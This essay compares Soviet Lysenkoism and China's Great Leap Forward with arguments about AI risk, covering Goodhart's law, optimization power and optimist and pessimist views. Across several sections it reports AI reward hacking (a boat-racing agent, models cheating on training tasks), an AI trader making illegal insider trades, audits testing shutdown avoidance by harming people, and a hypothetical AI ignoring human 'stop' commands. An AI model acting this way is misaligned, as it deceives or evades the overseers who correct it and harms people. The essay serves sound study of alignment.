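# Lysenkoism, the Great Leap Forward and AI risk: incompetence or optimization power?

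## The two disasters, Goodhart's law and how they came to be compared

Lysenkoism was a doctrine about heredity and farming that the Soviet state backed from the 1930s until 1964. It takes its name from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and promised quick gains in harvests. The Great Leap Forward was China's campaign, from 1958 to the early 1960s, for rapid growth in steel and grain, during which a famine killed tens of millions of people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence cite states of this kind as a warning about what happens when somebody with a great deal of power drives at one objective. (An objective is whatever an agent or institution is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it believes.)

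People who doubt the warning argue that Stalin and Mao acted on false beliefs about wheat and steel, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know better. One reply is that true beliefs help an agent get whatever it is after, so they make matters worse if it is after the wrong thing. The optimists in this dispute think we can learn little about AI catastrophe from the historical cases, while the pessimists think the danger is greater than those cases suggest.

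### Lysenkoism

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and made his name with a technique called vernalization. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and a hard enough frost can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed of winter varieties and sowing it in spring instead, and he claimed that this would greatly raise yields. Chilling does shorten the plant's growing period, so a crop will sometimes ripen in a cold climate. But *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied the method before him and had not seen it raise yields. Lysenko also believed that the treatment changed the plant's heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false.

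Lysenko made this offer when the government badly wanted good news about food. Stalin's forced collectivization, which merged peasant farms into collectives under state control, had thrown agriculture into crisis by the end of the 1920s. Several leading breeders and plant scientists looked at vernalization in 1929, called it promising and advised thorough testing before wide use, but in 1931 the authorities ordered its immediate use. Geneticists said they would need four or five years to produce new crop varieties, while Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. The famine of 1932–1933 killed about six million people. Afterwards, the commissar for agriculture asked Nikolai Vavilov, the country's best-known geneticist, to give Lysenko full assistance.

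By 1935 vernalization had turned out to need an unrealistic amount of labour, and it could do harm because treated seed germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies, which suited Stalin, who was starting his terror. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. By then the state had shot, or was about to shoot, 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges. Vavilov, whom Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent had denounced to the prime minister, went to prison in 1940 and starved to death there in early 1943.

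Genetics research continued under attack until August 1948, when the academy held a session that Stalin had approved in advance. He had also reviewed the main speech himself. Lysenko was promising him a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800, or 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko closed by announcing that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, which meant that nobody could criticize it after that. One geneticist later estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs or rank afterwards.

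The Soviet state backed Lysenko for thirty-three years, from 1931, when it put his first technique into the fields, to October 1964. It dropped him when the Central Committee removed Nikita Khrushchev, who had succeeded Stalin as his patron. The near-total suppression of genetics was shorter, since a few biologists were lecturing on it again by 1955. Lysenko's followers still ran agricultural schools well after 1964. Almost all the socialist countries required their teachers to teach Lysenkoism. But China officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, two years before the Great Leap, so the Chinese disaster was not simply exported from the Soviet Union.

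It is hard to say how many people Lysenko's methods killed, because collectivization and grain seizures were already starving the Soviet countryside when he rose to prominence. Separating his share of the later shortages from theirs would require knowing how much the fields would have yielded without him.

### The Great Leap Forward

The Chinese campaign called for more steel, much more grain and the creation of communes. Mao Zedong, who led the Communist Party, wanted China to pass Britain in steel output within fifteen years, and people across the country built small furnaces in fields and backyards, most of which could make only unusable pig iron. Farms were supposed to produce much more grain, but officials were moving many rural workers into industry at the same time, according to *Aftershock*, a study of company bosses who lived through the famine. By the end of 1958 nearly all Chinese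 peasants belonged to communes, which averaged about 5,000 households each.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain how food moved through this system. The government had abolished private property in land and banned private trade in grain. Peasants harvested and stored grain together, and around November the state took its share from the communal depots in a compulsory purchase called procurement. The procured grain fed city workers, paid for imports of industrial equipment, and went into reserves against natural disasters. What remained fed the peasants in communal kitchens. They could not store food privately, and the government stopped them from moving away, so when a village's kitchen ran out, its people had almost no other way to get food.

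Grain output grew nearly every year from 1949 to 1957, then fell in a few regions in 1958 and across much of the country in 1959 and 1960. *Famine Exposure Has Disease‐Specific, Age‐Specific and Sex‐Specific Effects on Different Non‐Communicable Diseases*, a health study of survivors, puts the total drop at about a quarter. Survivors who have talked to historians remember kitchens that served large helpings and then suddenly had nothing. Local stores from the 1959 harvest ran out in early 1960, and deaths, mostly of small children and the old, peaked that spring. Disease causes many of the deaths in most famines, but an unusually large share of the victims of this one starved.

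Estimates of the death toll over three years range from 16.5 to 45 million, according to Meng and her co-authors. The lowest is the demographer Ansley Coale's, from 1981, and the highest is the historian Frank Dikötter's, from 2010. Judith Banister's 1987 estimate falls between them at 30 million, the figure writers mention most often according to *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a 2023 comparison of five famines. Meng and her co-authors reckon that even the lowest estimate would make this the deadliest famine on record. Researchers still disagree about how much procurement, inflated harvest reports, the loss of farm labour and the weather each contributed to it.

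### Goodhart's law and optimization power

Neither government could directly observe the prosperity it said it wanted, so planners used a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in such as reported tonnes of grain. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader claim that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes the target.

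Steel shows how this happens. Tonnage is a decent proxy for industrial strength as long as the steel comes from steelworks whose customers need it to hold together. If the government instead tells every village to produce tonnes, tonnage can rise without any gain in industrial strength. This happened in 1958, when a good many of the tonnes were pig iron that nobody could use.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more precisely, as a case where the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and a proxy for it collapses because of optimization. They distinguish four variants by what breaks the relationship. They add that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

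Optimization power is a measure of how effectively an agent finds and carries out actions that score highly on its objective. A village making a half-hearted effort to raise its steel output figure might repair an old furnace, which also benefits the village. A village under real pressure searches further and may end up melting down its cooking pots. The harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find actions that raise its score but do nothing for the intended goal, or damage it.

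That definition combines two abilities, finding good actions and carrying them out. Finding them takes an accurate model of how the world works and what an action will cause, while carrying them out takes workers, machines and obedience. Stalin and Mao had obedience on a scale that few people have ever had, but their record at finding good actions looks much worse. Someone who calls them powerful optimizers and someone who calls them incompetent may be judging different abilities.

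### Two ways to fail

In a false-belief failure, an agent does harm because it is wrong about what its actions will cause. In a wrong-objective failure, the agent's beliefs are true, but it does harm because its objective leaves out something that matters. Goodhart's law can produce either, and a single inflated harvest report can involve both. A planner who wants people fed and trusts the report has a false belief, while an official who knows the barns are empty, but whose promotion depends on the report, has the wrong objective.

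An invented economy makes the difference easier to see. A planner governs 100 workers and 50 dependents, who are children, the old and the sick. Everyone needs half a tonne of grain a year, so feeding all 150 takes 75 tonnes. A worker makes either one tonne of grain or one tonne of steel a year. The planner assigns the work in spring and can't change it afterwards.

In case 1 the planner's beliefs are true, and he wants first to feed everyone and then to make as much steel as possible. He puts 75 workers on farms and 25 on steel, and nobody goes hungry.

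In case 2 he wants the same thing but believes that a farmer yields five tonnes. He therefore expects 15 farmers to grow the 75 tonnes and sends the other 85 to the furnaces. The 15 farmers bring in 15 tonnes, which feeds 30 people and leaves 120 unfed.

In case 3 the planner has true beliefs and wants only steel. He still needs farmers, because a starving worker makes no steel. One farmer grows enough for himself and one steelworker, so the planner gets the most steel by putting 50 workers on farms and 50 at the furnaces. The farmers' 50 tonnes of grain feed the 100 workers and leave nothing for the 50 dependents.

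In case 4 he wants only steel and also believes that each farmer can grow five tonnes. He thinks ten farmers can feed all the workers. They grow ten tonnes, enough for 20 people, and 130 go unfed.

| Case | Objective | Believed grain per farmer | Farms / steel | Grain harvested | Unfed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everyone fed, then steel | 1 t (true) | 75 / 25 | 75 t | 0 |
| 2 | Everyone fed, then steel | 5 t (false) | 15 / 85 | 15 t | 120 |
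| 3 | Steel only | 1 t (true) | 50 / 50 | 50 t | 50 |
| 4 | Steel only | 5 t (false) | 10 / 90 | 10 t | 130 |

An optimist can find a good deal of support in this table. The false belief leaves more people unfed than the bad objective does (120 against 50), and correcting it helps under either objective. The number unfed falls from 120 to none under the first planner, and from 130 to 50 under the planner who cares only about steel. The second improvement may last only while he needs workers.

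The cases differ in what happens in the second year. The planner in case 2 expected 75 tonnes and got 15, which is a catastrophe by his own values. If he is still in charge and his goals haven't changed, he will move people back to the farms. The planner in case 4 will do the same, but because he has food for only a fifth of his workforce and his steel plan has failed. Once he corrects his estimate, he is in case 3 and makes no further changes. The planner in case 3 got the grain and steel he forecast, so he has no reason to change the plan, and the dependents go hungry every year it runs. He bears them no ill will, but his goal doesn't include their welfare, and he feeds the workers only because steel production needs them.

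This suggests that the two failures can be told apart by giving the planner the truth and seeing whether the plan changes. Good error correction, in which mistakes are noticed, reported and reversed, should in principle fix a failure caused by false beliefs. It will fix a failure caused by a wrong objective only if someone with a different objective is in a position to do the correcting.

The ranking in the table depends on the size of the error, and five tonnes is a very large one. Suppose the well-meaning planner of case 2 overrates his farmers by only half, believing that each yields 1.5 tonnes. He then puts 50 people on farms and 50 on steel, harvests 50 tonnes, and leaves 50 people unfed, as in case 3. A historian who had only one year's figures for steel, grain and hunger could not tell a well-meaning mistake from a plan working as intended. She would need to know what the planner knew,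 and what he did after learning more. Real states are even harder to judge, because Mao and Stalin were at the top of long chains of officials who had their own reasons to report good harvests.

### Worley and Shah

Two AI researchers argued about dictators in almost these terms in a comment thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of how to get AI systems to do what people want. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, which Gordon Worley posted on 23 March 2020, proposed research into what human values are, arguing that people are confused about them and so could not check an AI's answer to that question. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for his Alignment Newsletter, agreed that people are confused but did not see why anyone had to clear up the confusion first. He wrote that his friends were confused about human values too and were still more or less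 aligned with him. Superintelligent AI systems that were otherwise like his friends sounded broadly fine to him.

Worley answered with Goodhart's law. He thought the kind of alignment that holds between friends "only works because of lack of optimization power", and that a superintelligence aligned to that degree would optimize so hard that it would stop being aligned.

Shah tried to clarify this with a thought experiment. He asked whether the world would be better or worse if one of your friends became ten times more intelligent, or gained the power to stop time for everything except themselves and a laptop. Worley said it would be worse. He argued that people bumble, so their good and bad actions mostly cancel out, but a much smarter friend who was slightly wrong about how to do good could do the harm that incompetence normally prevents. He based this intuition partly on dictators, who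 often make a mess of things even when they mean well, because power amplifies their mistakes and misunderstandings.

He conceded that a friend ten times smarter would also be ten times better at thinking through consequences, an advantage the dictators lacked. But he did not expect the added foresight to exactly offset the added power. In support, he cited the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

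The thesis does not support that step very well, because it concerns goals and the gap Worley had just admitted concerns foresight. If dictators do harm through misunderstandings, their failures come from false beliefs, and a mind that understood more would do less of that harm. His Goodhart argument is about an agent that understands perfectly well and pursues a target slightly different from the true one. To support it, he would have needed dictators who knew what they were doing.

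Shah replied that he did not share the intuition at all. He asked for specific examples of well-intentioned dictators who had done great harm. He expected to object either that they had not been well intentioned, or that they had lacked the power to impose decisions centrally and had used most of the power they had to stay in office. The second objection matters because a ruler occupied with fending off rivals is a poor model of a single mind pursuing a single aim, even if his power looks absolute from outside.

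Worley offered three examples: Stalin's collectivization of farms, the closing of Japan under the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu, and Hugo Chávez's nationalization of industries in Venezuela. He thought each was an attempt to achieve something the dictator considered laudable, not a grab for power. Neither man mentioned Lysenko or the Great Leap, but collectivization helped create the crisis in which Lysenko rose, and the Chinese communes took collectivization further.

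Instead of going through the list, Shah asked Worley why he thought the three policies had not been undone. He did not say why he was asking, but the question resembles the test of the second year. A ruler who means well and can see the results changes course, so a harmful policy that lasts for decades suggests that the ruler did not mean well, could not see the results, or was not really in control.

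Worley's answer was that the first two had been undone, eventually, after people got fed up. That is generous, since Soviet collective farms outlived Stalin by decades and Japan's closure outlived Iemitsu by two centuries. He said such policies persist because dictators and their successors go on believing that the good outweighs the harm. Either the policy serves some narrow purpose that they rank higher, or the truth is too hard to discover at the time. The first explanation is close to a wrong objective and the second is a false belief, and Worley did not say which one applied to collectivization.

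Shah also asked whether, if making the friends smarter was bad, Worley would make them dumber. Worley more or less accepted this. He thought humanity would be safer from itself with less intelligence, leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids, and said that one chimp wanting a lot of bananas does not put chimpanzees at risk of extinction.

Shah thought that a well-intentioned superintelligent AI could certainly make mistakes, some of them harmful on balance, but that these were unlikely to be existential catastrophes and the system as a whole should still do more good than harm. That forecast assumes the AI's intentions are good. Worley had objected that intentions which are only roughly good stop being good once backed by enough power, and Shah complained that Worley kept asserting this without arguing for it. Worley replied with a link to an earlier post of his.

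## The optimist case: the disasters came from false beliefs

Shah expected a well-meaning superintelligence to make mistakes that fall short of catastrophe, but he never said what had gone wrong with the dictators. Optimists have a ready answer, which is that Stalin and Mao were wrong about farming and metalworking. Nobody seems to have published the full argument in one place, though several writers defend pieces of it. Put in order, it runs like this:

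1. The policies failed by their own leaders' standards.
2. They failed because the leaders believed false things about crops, yields and furnaces.
3. A capable AI would not hold such beliefs.
4. So the cases are poor evidence that strong pursuit of a flawed objective ends in catastrophe.

*AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, presents the opposing view. It describes kings, generals, industrialists and bankers who all think they can see the world at a glance and command it. Each sets a goal and gets an unexpected result. In this view, AI mostly speeds up carrying out the goal and reduces the number of people who have to agree to it.

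An optimist can argue from that surprise that the rulers held a false belief, because they had expected something else. The planner in the invented economy who wanted only steel had a bad objective and was never surprised.

### The leaders' own standards

Mao didn't get the steel or grain he wanted, and Lysenko never delivered the miracle wheat he promised Stalin. These were failures however we interpret the two leaders' goals, because Stalin would have wanted the wheat even if he was indifferent to the peasants.

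The obvious objection is that Stalin and Mao had other aims, which they pursued fairly successfully. Each led his party until he died. Lysenko gave Stalin enemies to blame, and state-procured grain continued to pay for imported machinery. If a ruler mainly wants to stay in power and industrialize, he may find a famine in the countryside tolerable.

This objection is stronger in the Soviet case than in the Chinese one. China's leaders gave up the Leap within a few years, as people do when a plan fails. The Soviet state kept Lysenko for thirty-three years, which suggests that he served some purpose besides increasing harvests.

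### What the leaders believed

The simplest way to test the next premise is to imagine correcting the belief. If Mao had known in 1958 that village furnaces would turn out mostly useless metal, he would have had no reason to build them under any goal he plausibly had. The labour shortage on the farms also depended on a false belief. Officials moved many rural workers into industry while expecting far more grain, which makes sense only if they overestimated how much a farmer can grow. The well-meaning planner in the invented economy made the same mistake.

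One can object that the government was offered the truth and rejected it. The authorities ordered farms to use vernalization without the tests that plant scientists had advised, and they backed Lysenko because he promised new varieties sooner than the geneticists did. People who want something badly enough to back whoever promises it soonest will end up with false beliefs, and in that case their desire caused some of the damage.

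An optimist can grant all this and reply that, whatever made Stalin credulous, the crops failed because the claims were false, and a ruler without his credulity would have avoided that failure. This reply works for seed and furnaces, but less well for decisions that contain no obvious factual mistake, such as how much grain to take from villages that were already short. False beliefs may therefore explain only some of the deaths.

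### Pinker, Loosemore and the clever fool

"Such beliefs" in the third premise could mean beliefs about wheat or beliefs about what people want. Lysenko's errors about wheat would be easier to avoid, because a machine able to run a country's farms would presumably know that chilling a seed does not change the plant's heredity. Optimists have mostly written about the other kind of error, where a powerful AI misunderstands an instruction badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

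The best-known version comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He criticizes stories in which an AI told to hold the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make paper clips turns everything in reach into paper clips. He calls these stories self-refuting. They assume that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements would be "yet so imbecilic" that it misunderstands what its makers wanted. In his view, engineers could not forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, because that ability is what intelligence is, and working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence too.

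Pinker's point extends easily to Lysenko and the Great Leap, though he mentions neither. An intelligent planner told to raise steel output would understand that the steel was for building things, and would not melt down usable cooking pots to make poor-quality iron.

The trouble is that Pinker also argues, earlier in the same chapter, that goals are extraneous to intelligence. He needs this to answer the fear that a clever machine would naturally want to dominate people. But if being smart is different from wanting something, a machine can be very smart and want only steel. It can balance conflicting goals only if it has more than one. The planner who wants steel and nothing else has no conflict to balance. (Pessimists build their main reply on this gap between understanding what people want and caring about it.)

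Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a clever fool is a contradiction in terms. His example is an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He sees a "glaring inconsistency" between being clever enough to be unstoppable and believing that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, which would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

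Loosemore thinks such stories tacitly assume what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which nothing can make the AI suspect its reasoning went wrong once it has reached a conclusion. But a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges, that its probabilities can be off, and that it cuts its searches short when it runs out of resources. If the programmers tell the nanny that the drip is a perfect example of the kind of error it knows it can make, the disaster happens only if the nanny doesn't care. Loosemore expects an AI in this position to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

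The Soviet state came close to adopting this doctrine in August 1948, when Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report. An optimist can say that a machine that knew it was fallible would never have done that. But the episode is also a problem for Loosemore, because his example of a mind that weighs many considerations at once is the human being, and a government of human beings lived with the contradiction for another sixteen years. Officials could lose their jobs for objecting, and it is not obvious that intelligence alone makes an agent resolve a contradiction when it benefits from leaving it alone.

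Loosemore's argument also depends on the drip being an error. If the AI's objective is a count of happy brain signals, the drip raises the count. An AI that knows it makes mistakes would then have a reason to check that the drip works, but no particular reason to ask the programmers what they meant by happiness.

### Testing before use

Optimists also expect people to catch a badly behaved machine early. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision.

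Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. They concede that training an agent this way on a single objective for a long time notoriously goes wrong. One boat-racing program learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they think that in the open-ended real world such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous. Of these writers' claims, this is the closest to the optimist's reading of the backyard furnaces, where people worked very hard to raise one number and produced junk.

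They call this gradual testing a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology, but the Soviet government skipped it with vernalization.

To explain why, Pinker borrows an idea from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A healthy society uses what its members notice to govern itself, while a dysfunctional one imposes control from the top down through dogma and authority. The dysfunctional kind describes Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China well, which gives the optimist a second argument, that the disasters happened in closed societies and that open ones test their machines and fix them. Pinker's evidence is that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

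But those same figures show how open societies learn. These societies tolerated shocking rates of death and injury before they counted the accidents and changed the designs. This works if early accidents are small enough that plenty of people survive to learn from them, but pessimists worry about one that is too large for that.

Pinker did not change his mind when language models arrived. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who fear AI reason from one dubious assumption to the next until their conclusions are no longer grounded in experience.

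### Barnett and the language models

The evidence that machines can grasp what people mean has improved greatly since Loosemore wrote, mostly after Pinker's chapter. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) reexamined the writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warned early about misaligned AI. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a building and throws her out. His colleague Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey ordered it to fill a cauldron, as a pretty realistic fictional depiction of AI.

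Barnett points out that an order can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to capture what you wanted, or it may capture it perfectly and the recipient may not want to obey. He reads MIRI as having expected both problems to be hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made the first problem look much easier. It usually did what people intended even when their wording was loose, and it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person. Because its judgments were in plain text, an engineer could in principle use them to score outcomes for another system. Barnett says explicitly that he is not claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

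If a planner had used such a scoring function in 1958, it would have given a terrible score to a year with more pig iron but kitchens without food, and he would no longer have needed tonnage as a proxy for prosperity. This is probably the optimist's best answer to Goodhart's law, because it narrows the gap between the proxy and the goal.

But the model's verdict is now itself a proxy. A planner who searches through millions of plans for the one with the highest score may well find plans that the model rates wrongly, much as villages under pressure found ways to make tonnes of useless iron. Barnett anticipates the objection that average human judgement may not be good enough, and replies that any higher standard would be unreasonable and inconsistent with the one MIRI's essays implied. But the fact that MIRI's essays implied a standard doesn't show that meeting it would be safe. In 1960, villagers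 with average judgement could also tell a full kitchen from an empty one, but they had no way to make the government act on what they knew.

The claim has since grown bolder. According to *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), people could not convey their intentions to a computer ten years ago and now they can. If a child asks a chatbot how to find the farm that the family dog went to live on, the chatbot works out that it should refer the child to their parents. Two training methods get much of the credit. With InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a small model on human feedback, and people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. With Constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's Claude models, a model generates its own training examples under a list of principles in ordinary English.

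The same essay has a caveat that matters for long-term plans. Today's models lack effective long-term memory, so their values only have to hold until the conversation resets, which is the easiest possible version of the problem. People can also bypass those values with tricks, and sometimes the values fail on their own.

Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, addresses Goodhart's law more directly. Drawing on work up to 2025, he thinks models keep getting better at doing what their developers intend as companies apply more reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of the classic prediction that heavy optimization on proxies will produce AIs that value things people don't. The models do cheat on their training tasks, but less than he would have expected, and they admit it when asked. He describes himself as fairly but not fully convinced.

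One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment in which an AI stock trader, under pressure from its managers, makes an illegal insider trade. When the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged this, the trader almost never did it, and when they strongly encouraged it, it almost always did. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the AI had been guessing what its bosses wanted. If he is right, this was a small-scale failure caused by a false belief, and a clear instruction fixed it. The comparison with the Great Leap Forward is less reassuring, because Chinese officials who inflated their harvest reports had correctly guessed what their bosses wanted.

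*Alignment is not solved*, by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, describes automated audits in which one model puts another in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and a third model judges how the tested model behaves. Models from early 2025 had worried Leike enough that he wrote an internal memo about them. By the audits' measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November of that year. Leike is evaluating his own employer's models, and he calls the measure very imperfect.

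He also thinks the hard part is still to come. Once models are so capable that people can't follow much of what they do, improving them would feel like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. A minister in Beijing reading harvest figures from provinces he never visited was in a similar position. A commenter on Leike's post argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that if one model or a few closely related ones did all the research, they might all make the same mistakes.

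### Two gaps in the third premise

Most of this evidence is about understanding wishes, and Pinker himself supplies an objection to extending it to beliefs about crops. He makes fun of the idea that an AI would know everything, because knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which takes time. A cleverer geneticist than Vavilov would still have had to wait for the wheat to grow. An AI that tried something new to everyone would start with some wrong beliefs, as people do. It is reasonable to hope that it would hold them less firmly than Lysenko held his and drop them sooner. This claim is weaker than the third premise, but it may be all the optimist needs, provided the first mistakes are survivable.

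It also matters whom the AI replaces. If it takes Mao's place and gives the orders, its accurate beliefs replace his false ones, but if a person still gives the orders and the AI carries them out, the false beliefs can remain. In the genie stories, the person who made the wish is surprised by the result, though the genie may have known what would happen. A capable AI in the position of a county official could know that the barns were empty, but this would help the villagers only if it told someone who then changed the plan.

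### What the argument proves if it succeeds

Even if all of these premises hold, the conclusion is only about how much the historical cases should change someone's opinion, which we can work out.

Call the claim that strong pursuit of a flawed objective ends in catastrophe the Goodhart thesis. Take a reader who gives it a 20% chance before she considers any history, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule tells her how to update:

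new odds = old odds × (probability of the Great Leap if the thesis is true ÷ probability of the Great Leap if it is false)

If she thinks the disaster was twice as likely with the thesis true as with it false, she multiplies 1:4 by 2 and gets 2:4, or two chances in six, so she moves from 20% to 33%. But if the optimist persuades her that leaders so wrong about grain and steel would have caused the famine whether or not the thesis is true, the disaster is equally likely either way. She then multiplies by 1 and stays at 20%.

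So if the optimist wins the argument completely, her estimate falls by thirteen percentage points, back to where it started. If she concludes that AI is safe because Mao was merely ignorant, she has gone below 20% without evidence for doing so. To justify going that low, she would need evidence that is more likely if the thesis is false, such as a long record of powerful systems that pursued flawed objectives hard and did little harm. The Great Leap adds nothing to such a record. Leike's audits might be a small start on one, though he says the models aren't yet superhuman.

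She may also be unsure of the premises, and Pinker's complaint about piling up assumptions applies to optimists as well. If she gives each of the three premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Suppose the disaster is no evidence if they all hold, and twice as likely under the thesis if any of them fails. The multiplier then averages about 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 4, or roughly 27%.

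## The pessimist case: an accurate model makes a wrong objective more dangerous

A pessimist can accept that a capable AI would not share Mao's beliefs about furnaces. True beliefs help an agent get whatever it wants. The planner who wanted only steel had true beliefs and left 50 people unfed every year. The pessimist asks what happens when a planner like that becomes more capable.

### Knowing and wanting

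Loosemore thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would see that nobody wants the dopamine drip. Rob Bensinger answers him in *The genie knows but doesn't care*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. Bensinger imagines summoning a superintelligence and wishing for his values to be fulfilled, with terrible results. He concludes that the genie understood him and didn't care what he meant. If it had been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, it would not be a superintelligence, and it doesn't hate him, since nobody built it to.

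One reader points out in the comments that we use the word "mistake" for both false beliefs and wrong goals. Suppose we write a program to calculate the path of a tennis ball and move a racket to hit it, but the racket always moves out of the way because somebody put in a wrong instruction. We call this a mistake because we wanted the racket to hit the ball. But the program calculated the path correctly, and a more accurate calculation would only make it better at dodging.

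A clever AI might well find the wrong instruction, but it would have no reason to fix it, because it chooses what to do by the objective it already has. Bensinger adds that the programmers have to supply the objective while the AI is still simple and while they don't fully understand human values themselves. By the time the AI understands those values better than they do, it is already pursuing something else.

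A critic quoted by the commenters objects that an AI has to care about many things to work at all, such as having accurate beliefs, and asks why caring about what people mean should be harder. Bensinger answers that accurate beliefs are useful for nearly every goal, while being friendly to people is useful for very few. For example, an AI that wants only steel has a reason to learn metallurgy, but it has a reason to be kind only as far as kindness helps it produce steel.

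The timing argument looks weaker than it did when he wrote. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's AI systems start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up concepts like honesty and harmlessness very early. Developers can then train the behaviour they want into a system that already has those concepts. A system can still understand honesty without caring about it, as the essay accepts, but programmers no longer have to explain human values to a machine that can't follow the explanation.

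Yudkowsky made a similar clarification in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his essay about a genie and a mother in a burning building. He explained that his point was about what an AI would want, not what it could understand. On that reading, GPT-4's grasp of human intentions doesn't count against his argument, and much of Barnett's disagreement with MIRI is over what MIRI had predicted.

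### Goodhart's Curse

So far this shows only that a clever AI could have a wrong objective. The pessimist must also explain why a nearly right objective would do more harm as the AI became more capable. Yudkowsky's explanation is an effect he named Goodhart's Curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the effect starting from how auctions work.

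Suppose several people bid for an item worth $10, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low. The winner probably guessed too high, so winners tend to regret their bids even though the bidders as a group were unbiased.

The same thing happens when one person chooses among many options. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and your estimates of them are typically off by about $2. Another five would each lose you $20, and your estimates of those are typically off by about $100. None of the estimates is biased, but if you take the action with the highest one, you will pick a bad action about nine times in ten. This is because the larger errors usually push at least one bad action's estimate above all the good ones. On average you lose about $17, compared with $5 if you chose at random.

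Let V stand for what people truly value and U for the score an AI tries to raise. U may match V on average but be too high for some outcomes. A search for high values of U tends to find those outcomes, because an error that raises the score looks just like a good result. The AI needs no malice to exploit these loopholes. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so it finds smaller loopholes and exploits them more.

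An optimist can reply that errors in an estimate are false beliefs, which a capable AI would correct. Arbital's answer introduces a third letter, T, for the formal target that the programmers gave the AI, hoping it matched V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. The optimist is right that learning removes some of the errors by bringing U closer to T, but it does not narrow the gap between T and V.

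Suppose the programmers define human values as whatever human brains want, in some precise sense. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence and listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that, under the definition it was given, brains want heroin most of all. It is now certain of its objective, so people shouting "stop!" give it no new information, and it carries on. The definition was wrong from the start, but people were safe as long as the AI knew too little about brains to ignore their warnings.

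This is the clearest example of the pessimist's thesis, because accurate beliefs cause the disaster. It depends on the AI having a fixed definition to become certain about. An AI with a looser understanding of what people want, one always open to revision, might keep listening to them. The concern on Arbital is that somebody has to specify how the revision works, and the same search could exploit an error there.

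### Which variants true beliefs would cure

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law help show how much knowledge can achieve. They describe a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a metric because he can't observe the goal directly.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. If true harvests vary from county to county as much as the errors in the reports do, and both follow a bell curve, a county that reports 40 tonnes above average will, on average, be only 20 tonnes above it. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided with any inexact metric. But a regulator who knows how large the errors tend to be will expect the shortfall, and the county with the highest report still has the highest expected harvest.

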